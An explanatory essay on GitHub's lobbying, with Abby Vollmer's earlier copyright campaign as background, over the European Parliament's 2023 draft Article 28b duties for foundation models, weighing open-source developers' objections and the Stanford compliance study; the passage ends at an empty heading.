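# GitHub, Abby Vollmer and the European Parliament's 2023 draft duties for foundation models

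## GitHub's position before July 2023 and Abby Vollmer's role

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 28b of that draft put duties on all suppliers of foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It did not exempt models released under open-source licences. GitHub, the code-sharing site where Abby Vollmer was Director of Platform Policy, argued together with several open-source and research groups that volunteers and researchers could not meet some of these duties.

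### The law and its vocabulary

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, but it cannot pass laws itself. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure* that it and the Parliament, which citizens elect, each examine and amend the Commission's proposal. The proposal becomes law only if both agree on the same text. To reach agreement, they can hold trilogues, informal negotiations among representatives of all three institutions, whose outcome still needs formal approval.

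By the summer of 2023 there were three versions of the AI Act: the Commission's original, the Council's, agreed in December 2022, and Parliament's, which passed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Only Parliament's version contained Article 28b, which was an opening position for negotiations and had no legal force.

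Most duties in the Act fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market (supplies it as a product) or puts it into service (supplies it for use). Under the final Act's definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Article 3*, supply counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Someone who uploads a free model to a public website therefore needs to know whether the upload is a commercial activity, and much of GitHub's lobbying aimed to have the law state clearly that it is not.

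Such a person uploads mostly a file of numbers, the model's weights. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (EleutherAI, GitHub and four other organisations, 2023) explains to legislators that developers choose an architecture for the model, then set its weights by training it on data. The trained model turns new inputs into outputs that reflect the patterns in that data. Running the model takes further software, and the two together make up an AI system. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for others to download. Anyone can then run the model, study it, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular task at a fraction of the original cost. Whether an open release is also open source depends on the licence and on what comes with the weights, and EleutherAI and its co-signatories conceded that there was not yet a settled definition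 of open-source AI.

### What GitHub knew and what it stood to gain

GitHub had good reason to claim that it understood these developers. In its October 2022 position paper, *EU AI Act*, GitHub reported 83 million developers on the site, more than 22 million of them in Europe. By July 2023 it hosted nearly 1.8 million repositories (project folders) devoted to machine learning. According to EleutherAI and its co-signatories, nine of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and startups, and only two to large technology companies.

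GitHub is also a business, owned by Microsoft since 2018, and it sells Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. As a host, it gains when people upload freely and loses if the law treats it as a distributor of everything they upload. Its interest as a seller of AI products is more mixed. A rule that frees developers of open components and burdens the companies that build on them would burden GitHub as the seller of Copilot, though such companies also profit from a steady supply of free components. These interests don't make GitHub's arguments wrong, but when GitHub spoke for volunteers it was also speaking for itself, as it had done before over copyright.

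### Vollmer and the copyright campaign

GitHub's author page, *Abby Vollmer*, describes her as Director of Platform Policy and Counsel, working mainly on content moderation, policy positions and contact with policymakers. Her best-documented European campaign began in March 2018 with a post on GitHub's blog, *EU wants to require platforms to filter uploaded content (including code)* (2018). The Commission had proposed a copyright directive whose Article 13 would make platforms monitor uploads for infringement. The Commission had music and video in mind, but the wording covered any site where users upload copyrighted works, which include code.

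Vollmer opened the post with a mock error message in which a copyright filter rejects a programmer's upload. She objected that filters would make more mistakes with code than with songs. A program often has many contributors and layers, with different licences for different parts, so false alarms are likely. When a filter wrongly removes one component, the programs that depend on it stop working. She urged developers to write to policymakers and ask them to exclude "software repositories".

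In April 2018 both the Council and Parliament were proposing to exempt platforms for developing open-source software, but only non-profit ones, which would not have helped GitHub. After Parliament's vote that September, Vollmer wrote in GitHub's *What’s next for the EU copyright proposal?* that most open-source development happens on platforms "like GitHub" that are not non-profits. By then Parliament had dropped the non-profit limit, but the Council had not. In October GitHub held an event in Brussels with the software company Red Hat and the lobby group OpenForum Europe and met the negotiators, according to GitHub's *EU copyright update* (2018).

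The campaign worked. Article 2(6) of the 2019 directive, in its *General Provisions*, exempts open-source software platforms from the filtering rules even if they are for-profit, whereas online encyclopedias and scientific repositories must be not-for-profit to qualify. Vollmer reported in GitHub's *The EU Copyright Directive* (2019) that policymakers had admitted they were not thinking about software when they drafted the proposal. The technology site TNW credited the amendment to GitHub's efforts under Vollmer and Tal Niv, the company's vice-president of law and policy. The Free Software Foundation Europe also claimed a share in raising awareness in its *Copyright Directive* (2019).

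Vollmer was not satisfied with the result. She told TNW in March 2019 that she worried about services that fell just outside GitHub's exemption, and that a law made of carve-outs serves only "the people who had the means to go to Brussels and lobby". She was talking about copyright, but her remark applies equally well to the open-source exemption GitHub later requested in the AI Act.

GitHub's public statements on the AI Act bear the names of Thomas Dohmke, then its chief executive, Shelley McKinley, its chief legal officer, and Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager. None of its statements on Article 28b bears Vollmer's name. Her copyright work is relevant to the later dispute because, in July 2023, EleutherAI, GitHub and their partners cited the 2019 exemption as their first example of EU law accommodating open source.

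### October 2022: a model is not a system

When GitHub published its position paper, it saw the danger in the Council's working draft. The draft covered "general purpose AI systems", those meant for broadly applicable functions such as speech recognition or translation, and expressly included open-source ones. Article 4a(2) applied the duties even to developers who supplied only a pre-trained model for someone else to fine-tune.

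GitHub replied with an argument about the definition of an AI system. It described the software behind a working AI product as six layers: computing infrastructure, the choice of algorithm, training and evaluation, the model, the software that serves the model, and the interface. The Act regulated systems, and a model is only one of the six layers. GitHub therefore proposed adding a sentence to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law. The sentence would exclude code and pre-trained models "incapable of producing outputs directly" from the definition of AI systems.

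The premise is true, since a file of weights does nothing until other software runs it. But this holds for every model, however large or capable. The missing layers are also easy to get. GitHub's own example of serving software, TensorFlow Serving, is an open-source project on its site. Under this definition, a developer could have published a very powerful model without having any duties under the Act, and someone else could have turned it into a system with only free tools.

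GitHub made four other requests in the paper:

- The law should make clear that platforms such as GitHub are not "distributors" of AI systems. GitHub compared them to logistics companies that carry parts between manufacturers.
- The exemption for research and development should cover the sharing of open-source code and models.
- Article 4a(2) should go, because fine-tuning is itself development, and because a separate proposal on AI liability would already push companies to choose well-documented models.
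- Open-source AI systems should stay outside the Act until someone puts them into service, and the duties should then fall on that person.

GitHub based the last of these on the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022). Axel Voss was the member in charge of that opinion, and Vollmer had compared his amendments with rival texts during the copyright fight. GitHub also tightened the committee's wording so that the Act would cover an open-source system in a high-risk use, such as one that affects access to jobs or education, whether or not anyone paid for it. GitHub argued that a looser rule would tempt companies to open-source their systems just to escape regulation.

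### February 2023: exempt the developers

Dohmke made the case more bluntly in a speech in Brussels on 3 February 2023, which he published as GitHub's *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023). He said that open-source developers should be exempt from the AI Act and that the compliance burden "should fall on entities shipping products". He argued that these developers are often volunteers, that many hold two jobs, and that they have no compliance departments. In the same speech he promoted Copilot as a tool that lets developers write code in half the time.

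His main example, Stable Diffusion, does not fit that description very well. It is an image generator that came out of a Munich university in August 2022. By his own account, a non-profit, an open-source collaborative and two companies had supported the work, and the training took thousands of specialised chips and more than €500,000. Volunteers later got the model to run on a smartphone. But the organisation that trains a large model is in a very different position from the hobbyist who improves it. One exemption for "open source developers" covers both, though Parliament was about to treat them separately.

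### April 2023: strike one clause

By 23 March 2023, Parliament's negotiators had a draft exemption that gave open-source developers most of what GitHub had wanted in October. The Act would not apply to open-source "AI components" unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Developing components together, or posting them in an open repository, would not count as placing them on the market. Developers would not have to help companies that built on their components.

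Another sentence was then added, which withheld the exemption from the general-purpose models described in Article 28b. GitHub and seven other organisations asked for that sentence to be removed before a vote due on 26 April. Their letter, *AI Act open source exemption*, which Open Future has published, was addressed to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who were steering the Act through Parliament, and to Sergey Lagodinsky and Voss. The other signatories were the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Wikimedia, Creative Commons, OpenForum Europe and Open Future.

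This was a narrower request than Dohmke's. The signatories accepted that the Act should cover every commercially deployed open-source system and every high-risk one, and they called much of the draft's scope "well-reasoned". They also agreed that general-purpose AI carries risks that call for regulation. But they argued that a group like EleutherAI, which releases models for scientists and auditors to study and does not deploy them, would have to spend its time on conformity paperwork under Article 28b. They added that regulators benefit from models that outsiders can examine. For general-purpose models, they still asked for a complete exemption, as long as nobody deployed the model commercially or in a high-risk use.

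They did not get it. The text Parliament adopted in June kept both the exemption for other components and the exclusion, which now used the term "foundation models".

### July 2023: accept some duties, contest the rest

The tone changed quickly. On 17 July, in the *Fortune* article *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*, McKinley (2023) praised Parliament's exemption and wanted it in the final law. On foundation models, she no longer asked for the exclusion to be removed. She wrote that it was "unclear" how open-source developers, academics and non-profits could comply with obligations designed for products, and asked for requirements that were feasible and proportionate to a model's risk.

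Nine days later, six of the eight April signatories, all but Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe, published their joint paper. Introducing it in the post *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023), GitHub still warned that the Act might treat upstream projects "as if they are commercial products". Cihon told Tech Brew (2023) that GitHub had had its "work cut out" in teaching policymakers what open source contributes. But the paper went further than McKinley had. In it, EleutherAI, GitHub and their partners called a number of Parliament's obligations justified, and proposed applying some of them to all foundation models on the market or in service and reserving the heavier ones for a smaller group.

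The coalition even preferred Parliament's concept of a "foundation model" to the Council's approach. The Council's final text still covered general-purpose systems supplied as open-source software and contained the clause that GitHub had tried to remove in October. The coalition recommended that the trilogue drop the Council's approach and work from a better definition of "foundation model". Nine months earlier, GitHub had wanted the definition of an AI system to exclude pre-trained models.

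GitHub never publicly explained the shift, but timing probably accounts for most of it. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the October paper, and Parliament wrote its foundation-model provisions in response to the rise of generative AI. By July both co-legislators had adopted texts that covered open general-purpose models, so a complete exemption would have required both to back down. It was easier to argue about which duties a volunteer project could perform.

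## What Article 28b required and whether it covered open releases

Article 28b set out the duties in four paragraphs, which appear as Amendment 399 in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). Right after the vote on 14 June, Dragoş Tudorache asked for the text to go back to committee so that the trilogue could begin, according to Parliament's minutes.

The first paragraph of Article 28b required a provider to comply with the whole article before making a foundation model available on the market or putting it into service. This applied however the provider distributed the model, and Parliament listed standalone models, models inside a product, models offered as a service and models under "free and open source licences".

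Article 28b also applied regardless of a model's size, because Parliament's definition of a foundation model set no threshold for computing power or number of users. The draft defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources above a very high threshold, but Article 28b did not use the term. Parliament excluded only models built for a narrow set of applications, and it did so in a recital. In July 2023 EleutherAI and its co-signatories estimated that several hundred open models met the definition.

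### The duties

Under Article 28b(2), the provider had to:

- (a) identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them before and during development, and document the risks that remained;
- (b) use only datasets under "appropriate data governance measures", which meant checking whether the sources were suitable, looking for biases and mitigating them;
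- (c) achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand the model's behaviour), corrigibility (how well they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and test for them extensively;
- (d) apply standards for saving energy and resources, and design the model so that its consumption can be measured and logged;
- (e) write technical documentation and instructions good enough for companies that build high-risk systems on the model to meet their own duties;
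- (f) set up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures and assigned staff, to ensure compliance with the article;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

Paragraph 3 also required the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the model went on the market or into service.

Some of these duties were less strict than they look. Points (a) and (c) mentioned independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method, so it was debatable whether a provider had to hire any. Parliament allowed providers to "experiment" with how they met the quality management requirement. It also suspended the energy-saving duty until the relevant standards existed, though the sentence about measuring and logging came after the suspension in the text and seems to have applied from the start. Article 28b did not require an outside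 body to certify the model. Parliament acknowledged in Recital 60h that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for third-party audits were still being developed.

The bigger difficulty was knowing how much developers had to do to comply. In Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Paul Keller complained that the word "appropriate" occurs six times in Article 28b. It appears twice in each of points (a) to (c). EU product law often sets a goal and leaves the detail to standards bodies, so the wording was less careless than it sounds. Under Article 40 of the draft, a foundation model that met the official standards would have counted as complying with the Article 28b requirements those standards covered. But the Commission had until two months after the Act took effect to request the standards, so developers reading the draft in 2023 had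 only its general wording to go on.

Paragraph 4 covered generative AI, systems intended to produce content such as text, images, audio or video. Providers of the models behind these systems had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know they were dealing with AI. They also had to build in safeguards against illegal output, without prejudice to freedom of expression, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The same duties applied to anyone who specialised a foundation model into a generative system, which could include someone who had only fine-tuned it.

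Commentators disagreed about the copyright summary. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, described it as a list of copyrighted materials, which is more than the text asks for. Writing as a Hugging Face employee, he thought an existing tool would be enough. Users of StarCoder, an open model that writes code, could already search its training data for code that matched the model's output and look up the licence. Open Future objected that the summary covered only copyrighted works, and asked for disclosure of all kinds of training data for every type of AI system.

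### Why Parliament regulated the original developer

The Commission originally proposed to regulate particular uses of AI. In Recitals 60e to 60h, Parliament explained why it wanted to regulate the model as well. One foundation model can end up in "countless" other systems, so a flaw in the model can spread to all of them. The companies that build those systems have no control over how the developer trained the model, and they are often the weaker party. Parliament concluded that a fair division of responsibility had to include the original developer. It added that these duties did not mean treating foundation models as high-risk systems.

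An example in the July paper supports this argument but also shows its limits. Lensa, an app that turns personal photos into glamorous illustrations, produced sexualised images of women. It ran on Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on a dataset published by LAION, one of the paper's signatories. The problem came at least partly from that dataset, the kind of upstream flaw that worried Parliament. But because the dataset was open, a reporter could search it and find specific images that encouraged the behaviour. EleutherAI and its partners pointed out that outsiders cannot do this with a closed model.

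So Parliament's argument is weaker when a developer publishes everything, since companies downstream can then inspect the training data themselves. The argument still largely holds when a developer publishes only the weights because, as the July paper itself explains, the training data and methods are not apparent from the finished system. Even with full access, a small company that finds a flaw may not be able to afford to retrain the model.

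### One upload, two readings

Suppose a non-profit trains a language model and uploads the weights to a public repository under an open-source licence, without charging for the model, selling support or running a service. Parliament's text can be read either way on whether the non-profit would have to comply with Article 28b.

Read strictly, Article 28b covered open releases. Article 28b(1) expressly included models under open-source licences. Article 2(5e) exempted open-source "AI components", but it ended with the sentence "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models". Muñoz Ferrandis read the draft this way. So did Open Future, whose note on the committee vote in May concluded that open-source models would face the same obligations as all others. Parliament's decision to keep foundation models out of the exemption, despite the letter that GitHub and its allies had sent in April,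 also supports this reading.

On the lenient reading, the non-profit had no duties because uploading the model did not trigger Article 28b. The article applied when a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service. In Recital 12b, Parliament wrote that neither developing open-source AI components collaboratively nor "making them available on open repositories" should count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. If the upload was neither, the non-profit did not need an exemption, so it did not matter that Article 2(5e) did not give it one.

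This reading still leaves the mention of open-source licences in Article 28b(1) with something to do. It would catch businesses that publish a model under an open licence and make money around it. Recital 12b listed some signs of commercial activity:

- charging a price for the component, except in transactions between micro-enterprises;
- charging for technical support;
- providing a software platform through which the provider monetises other services;
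- using personal data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The non-profit in the example does none of these things. If it started selling technical support to pay for its next model, it could lose the recital's protection.

The lenient reading is vulnerable because Recital 12b covers "AI components", a term Parliament never defined. Recital 12a supports it slightly, since it includes models among the things people share under open-source licences and describes the exemption without the exclusion for foundation models. The triggers also differ slightly, with Article 28b(1) using "making available on the market" and Recital 12b using "placing on the market". This probably matters less, because placing a product on the market means making it available there for the first time.

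### Why the recital does not settle it

Recital 12b deals with almost exactly this case, but a recital cannot override an article. The leading statement of this rule is in the Court of Justice of the European Communities' judgment in *Nilsson & Ors* (1998). Sweden had prosecuted three people over inseminating cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed with a gene for excessive muscle. An EU directive barred member states from refusing bulls that another member state had tested and accepted. The Swedish court asked whether a recital about avoiding "impairment of the pedigree" allowed Sweden to make an exception. The Court of Justice answered that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions.

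Recitals can help to interpret ambiguous provisions, according to EUPATI's glossary entry *Recital (EU)*. Recital 12b can therefore help a court decide whether a free upload makes a model available on the market, which Article 28b left open, but it cannot give the non-profit back the exemption that Article 2(5e) took away.

On the wording alone, the lenient reading is probably better, since it gives each provision some effect. The strict reading fits better with what Parliament knew when it voted. Despite its short note, Open Future called the text ambiguous in its full analysis and hoped the trilogue would fix it. EleutherAI and its partners wrote only that Article 2(5e) "appears to exclude" foundation models. A volunteer group without a lawyer could hardly have relied on the lenient reading, and no court ever had to choose between the two. The final Act set a different rule that gave open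 models partial relief, which Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns, however, that researchers who publish on GitHub may still be liable.

The recitals and articles also conflicted on what the non-profit had to do for companies that used its model. In Recital 12c, Parliament wrote that developers of open-source components should not have to help such companies comply. It only encouraged these developers to publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's training, intended uses and limits. But Article 28(2) required the provider of a foundation model to supply documentation, technical access or other assistance when someone integrated the model directly into a high-risk system. The article is fairly explicit on this point, so the recital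 is less help.

### The same upload under the other two texts

According to Open Future, neither the Commission's text nor the Council's contained an open-source exemption. The non-profit would still have had little to fear from the Commission's text. EleutherAI and its partners read the 2021 proposal as covering a model only if someone built it into a high-risk system.

The Council's 2022 text is harder to apply. It put many of the requirements for high-risk systems on general-purpose ones, including open-source releases. But it exempted AI systems made for scientific research and all research and development on AI systems. The six organisations read this as protecting open collaborative development as well as limited research demos. Parliament's research exemption, Article 2(5d), was narrower because it ended once a system went on the market or into service and excluded testing in real-world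 conditions. If the non-profit had added a public demo of the model, Parliament's text might have been stricter than the Council's.

### A narrow exemption or a far-reaching one

Supporters of open source disagreed about how much Parliament had given them. Open Future thought it was very little. The exemption excluded foundation models and systems subject to transparency duties, which include those that interact directly with people. Open Future doubted that it covered anything except components "that are not functional in themselves".

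The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) was much happier. After the committee vote in May, its policy consultant Alexander Sander argued in FSFE's *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation* (2023) that the companies that profit from free software should bear the responsibility, and that Parliament had recognised this. In June, FSFE's *EU* welcomed a "far-reaching exemption" for non-profits and for projects up to the size of a micro-enterprise. That description was generous. The exemption in Article 2(5e) depended on the licence, and the article did not mention the developer's size or non-profit status. The June statement also did not mention that the exemption excluded foundation models.

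Much of the disagreement arose because the groups had different developers in mind. Developers who published a dataset, a code library or a small model for one task gained a lot from Parliament's text. Muñoz Ferrandis gave the example of an open model that a company uses to help run a power plant. The company would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but the model's developer would in principle be exempt. He called the move from regulating "AI systems" to exempting "AI components" quite a step forward. For developers of open language models, however, Open Future's account is closer to the text, since their best protection was one sentence in a recital.

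## Which duties open-source developers said they could not meet

Under the strict reading of the draft, a volunteer group that uploaded a language model would have had to comply with Article 28b in full. In July 2023, EleutherAI and its co-signatories named four duties that such a group would struggle to meet. As they read the draft, the group would have to run a quality management system, involve independent experts, log its energy use and keep records for ten years. They did not object to documentation, which they said every successful open project needs anyway to bring in new contributors.

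GitHub's Peter Cihon made a broader complaint in Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access*, where he called a requirement that developers show "full control of the development chain" controversial. Article 28b contains no such requirement. The phrase comes from the coalition's own paper, which uses it to summarise an assumption behind several of the duties, that one organisation employs the people, runs the computers and will still exist in ten years. The four objections vary greatly in strength.

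### The quality management system

EleutherAI and its partners called the quality system requirement the biggest obstacle, for two reasons. Such a system typically needs a final product, which determines the standards a project has to meet. It also needs dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology, and a volunteer project cannot pay for them.

The first reason is weak. Under Article 28b, the quality management system was meant to ensure and document compliance with the article itself. A project could write down who checks the training data, who runs the tests and who approves the documentation without knowing what anyone will build on the model. Volunteers already do some of this. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that EleutherAI built while it was still an informal group. The paper identifies a lead developer and a project manager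 and lists who worked on each part.

The point about staff is stronger. Somebody has to understand the article, follow the standards as they are published and take responsibility for the system, but volunteers come and go. The European Parliament gave some idea of what it meant by a quality system in Article 17, which required providers of high-risk AI to have written policies, procedures or instructions on matters such as technical specifications, data management and communication with authorities. The effort could be proportionate to the size of the organisation, but the provider still had to reach the necessary "degree of rigour". Parliament also wrote in a recital that providers with a system based on ISO 9001, a common quality standard, should only have to adapt it, which helps established companies but not volunteers.

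Article 28b did not refer to Article 17 or specify what a foundation model's quality system should contain, and only let providers "experiment". A lenient authority might have accepted a public page of procedures, but a strict one might have expected something close to a compliance department, which a group without a lawyer had good reason to fear. Cihon predicted in another 2023 interview that some non-profits would hire compliance staff as companies do, but that open development would more likely move outside the EU. He had no evidence for how many would leave.

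### Independent experts

The coalition wrote that Article 28b(2)(a) "could be interpreted to require" contracts with outside specialists, which would be expensive and, for many models, unnecessary. The wording offers little support for this reading, since Parliament named experts only as one possible method. The coalition referred to "independent auditors", a term point (a) does not use.

Law firms also interpreted the use of experts as optional. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), providers "may seek to rely on" them, and Fieldfisher wrote that providers can consult them. In Recital 60h, Parliament described "internal assessments" and again mentioned independent evaluators only as an example.

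Outside evaluation could still have become mandatory later, because under Article 28b providers had to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If large companies had made such evaluation routine, an authority might have come to expect it from everyone, though one clarifying sentence would have prevented this.

The coalition also argued that outsiders can examine open models anyway, often more easily than closed ones. Its best example is BLOOM, a multilingual language model from BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,200 researchers. BigScience released it with a search engine for the training data, so that anyone could look for private information or for test questions that had leaked into the data. But point (a) concerned risks before and during development, and people who download a finished model can only examine it afterward. BigScience, with more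 than 30 working groups, did involve many kinds of experts during development, though people who help build a model are not obviously independent of it.

### Energy use on someone else's computers

Open collaborations usually train their models on clusters they do not own. EleutherAI and its partners concluded that only the cluster's owner could measure and log energy use accurately.

Developers had been publishing figures all the same. Meta's researchers used a simple formula in *LLaMA* (2023), their paper on a family of language models:

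energy = chip-hours × power per chip × data-centre overhead

A team on a borrowed cluster knows how many hours it used and can look up the chips' power rating. It only has to ask the owner for the overhead, the extra electricity for things like cooling, or assume a value. Meta's team also estimated the figure for an earlier model, OPT, by assuming from its published logs that training took 34 days on 992 chips.

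EleutherAI itself tracked its energy use. Black, Biderman and colleagues reported 43.92 megawatt-hours over 1,830 hours of training, and 66.24 in total including testing and other work. The training figure works out to an average of exactly 24 kilowatts, so it looks more like hours multiplied by a fixed rate than a series of meter readings. The coalition may have had this difference in mind when it wrote "accurate".

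BLOOM is a harder case for the coalition, because BigScience trained it on Jean Zay, a French public computing facility. In *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience reported that training used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. It estimated emissions of about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent: 25 from that electricity, 45 from idle equipment and 11 from manufacturing the machines. The total is more than three times the figure for training electricity alone, and a team can hardly work out the idle share without help from whoever runs the cluster.

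The objection therefore has some force against a duty to meter energy use but little against a duty to estimate it. A better argument would have started from Parliament's proposal that models be "designed with capabilities enabling the measurement and logging" of consumption, including during use. A file of weights cannot log anything, and when a model is open, the software that could do the logging runs on other people's machines.

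### Ten years of records

Keeping the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years takes little work, and storing the files costs almost nothing, but it is unclear who would have this duty when the developer is not a legal entity. EleutherAI was, in the words of the coalition paper, "simply a volunteer group of researchers" for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

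If the draft had applied to GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022, an authority could have asked for its documentation until 2032. It is unclear whether the authority would have treated the whole group as the provider or singled out individual volunteers, and someone who had contributed only a few evenings of code would not have wanted either.

A group can solve this by setting up a non-profit, as EleutherAI eventually did, or by asking a university to keep the documents. But it would have had to do so before releasing the model, and a small non-profit can close within ten years. This objection is the hardest of the four to answer from the text, because Article 28b made no provision for groups without a legal form. Parliament could easily have fixed this by letting developers meet the duty by depositing the documents in a public archive.

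### The 2,464 registrations

In the April letter, GitHub and its allies wrote that EleutherAI had recently released 154 models for each of 16 architectures, which would mean "nearly 2500 registrations" (16 × 154 = 2,464). The July paper did not include registration among its four key problems.

The project was Pythia, a set of 16 language models that EleutherAI built for research. EleutherAI saved each model at 154 points in training and published all the copies, called checkpoints. *Pythia* (2023) explains that researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data the model had seen by that point, so they can study, for example, when a model starts to reproduce passages from its training data.

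The figure of 2,464 assumes that every checkpoint is a separate foundation model with its own entry in the database. That is technically right, since each checkpoint is a full set of weights that anyone can run, and the July paper described checkpoints as "models in themselves". But it is a doubtful reading of the law, because the registration form in Annex VIII of the European Parliament's text required the model's name, data sources, computing power, training time, risks and test results, and did not mention checkpoints. Pythia would have needed 16 entries if an authority had counted only finished models, or one if it had treated the whole set as a single model.

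Sixteen entries would have been tedious but manageable for a group that already publishes most of that information. But the draft did not rule out the larger number.

### What the Stanford study tested

The day after Parliament's vote, researchers at Stanford published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which assessed how far leading developers already met the draft. They scored one flagship model from each of ten providers on 12 requirements, giving 0 to 4 points for each, for a maximum of 48. Two of the researchers graded every model separately, using only public information, and the whole team then settled the differences. The two graders agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that discounts chance) of 0.74 out of a possible 1.

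BLOOM scored highest, with 36 points. GPT-NeoX scored 29, ahead of Google's PaLM 2 with 27 and OpenAI's GPT-4 with 25. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Meta's LLaMA scored only 21 despite its open release. According to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, Anthropic received 7 points and the German company Aleph Alpha 5, both well below GPT-4.

Open models did best on disclosing their data and computing resources, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points. Closed models did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12. The deployment items covered the labelling of machine-generated content, the EU countries where a model was available and the documentation for companies building on it. Risk mitigation, which Axios described as the closed models' advantage, was a separate item, and Bommasani and colleagues found that many providers scored poorly on it.

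The scores mostly measure what providers publish, which favours organisations that publish nearly everything. The *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released with the study, gave a provider one point each for publishing its energy use, its emissions, how it measured them and its efforts to reduce them. A provider could earn two of the four points for risk by listing risks and mitigations, without evidence that the mitigations worked.

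Stanford CRFM found 22 requirements in the draft but left ten out of its study, including the ones that matter most here. It left out quality management and registration because it considered them too ill-defined before the Act was in place, and the ten-year duty partly because ten years was much longer than foundation models had existed. The study therefore did not test the coalition's main objection or its objection about records. It did test energy reporting, and the result counts against the coalition. EleutherAI lost only one point across the five data and computing items, so it must have scored at least 3 out of 4 on energy.

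Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they had omitted some of the most substantive requirements and that their scores underestimate the difficulty of meeting all 22. Their conclusion that compliance was feasible applies to the 12 they scored. They supported it by noting that the higher of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement add up to 42. But one developer could not simply copy the best of both, because BigScience published its weights and OpenAI did not, and the researchers themselves said that open release makes deployment harder to monitor.

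### Developer or deployer

The coalition argued that duties should fall on whoever deploys the model. It based this on the practice in open-source software, where licences disclaim warranty and liability, and a manufacturer that builds a free component into its product must make sure the product complies. EleutherAI and its partners saw the same principle in two other EU proposals then under negotiation, on cybersecurity and product liability. They added that open-source components generally make up more than three-quarters of the software in a product. They saw open foundation models as mainly research artifacts, which others should adapt before putting them to use.

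The deployer knows what the model is for and often earns money from it. But the comparison with software is imperfect, because source code is usually enough to explain what an ordinary program does, while a company that has only a model's weights cannot trace a flaw the way a programmer traces a bug.

The European Parliament nearly accepted the coalition's argument in the case of developers who publish everything. It wrote in Recital 60f that a company offering a model as a service should keep cooperating with the businesses that build on it, unless it gave them the model along with enough information about its data and development to comply on their own. Pythia nearly meets that standard, unlike a model released only as weights.

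Stanford CRFM (2023) later called it "myopic" to place all burdens on downstream developers, partly because model providers often have the bargaining power to shape contracts. That is a good argument about companies that sell access to a model, but it applies much less to volunteers who give one away, and the centre also warned against unnecessary burdens on providers. There are also more than two parties who could bear the duties. In his analysis of the final law, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) separates foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Someone who fine-tunes an open model and uploads the result is neither the model's original developer nor its deployer.

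Nobody can recall published weights, which is a more serious difficulty for the coalition. Parliament's draft required the provider of a faulty high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The developer of an open model can take down the download page, but other people keep their copies. This is a strong reason to assess risks before release, but a much weaker one to demand a quality management system or a ten-year archive.

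Black, Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI defended the release of GPT-NeoX-20B partly by arguing that the organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had stronger models. They wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". By that reasoning, the developer of a more capable open model would have to make a new assessment before anyone deployed it.

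Outside scrutiny is not enough to get a model's problems fixed. The reporter who searched Stable Diffusion's training data could show where Lensa's sexualised images came from, but she could not make anyone retrain the model. The coalition conceded that openness and transparency alone are not sufficient, and asked for standards, oversight and clear liability when systems reach the market.

Finally, many open developers are not volunteers. Meta estimated that developing its LLaMA models took about 2,638 megawatt-hours, roughly 40 times EleutherAI's total for GPT-NeoX-20B. A company that can pay for that much electricity can pay for a compliance officer, so an open licence is a poor guide to what a developer can afford. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI, which helped to create Stable Diffusion, proposed a different distinction. It wanted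 the Act to encourage sharing by "everyday developers and independent researchers", but accepted "robust oversight" of models released commercially or deployed in systems of concern.

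## The two-tier proposal and the law that followed

GitHub and its allies tried to write a distinction like Stability AI's into Article 28b. Open Future, a member of the coalition, proposed an early version in May 2023. It set baseline requirements for every foundation model, including open ones, and further obligations for models "deployed at scale" or marketed for commercial purposes. It did not specify which duties belonged in which tier.

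### The five recommendations

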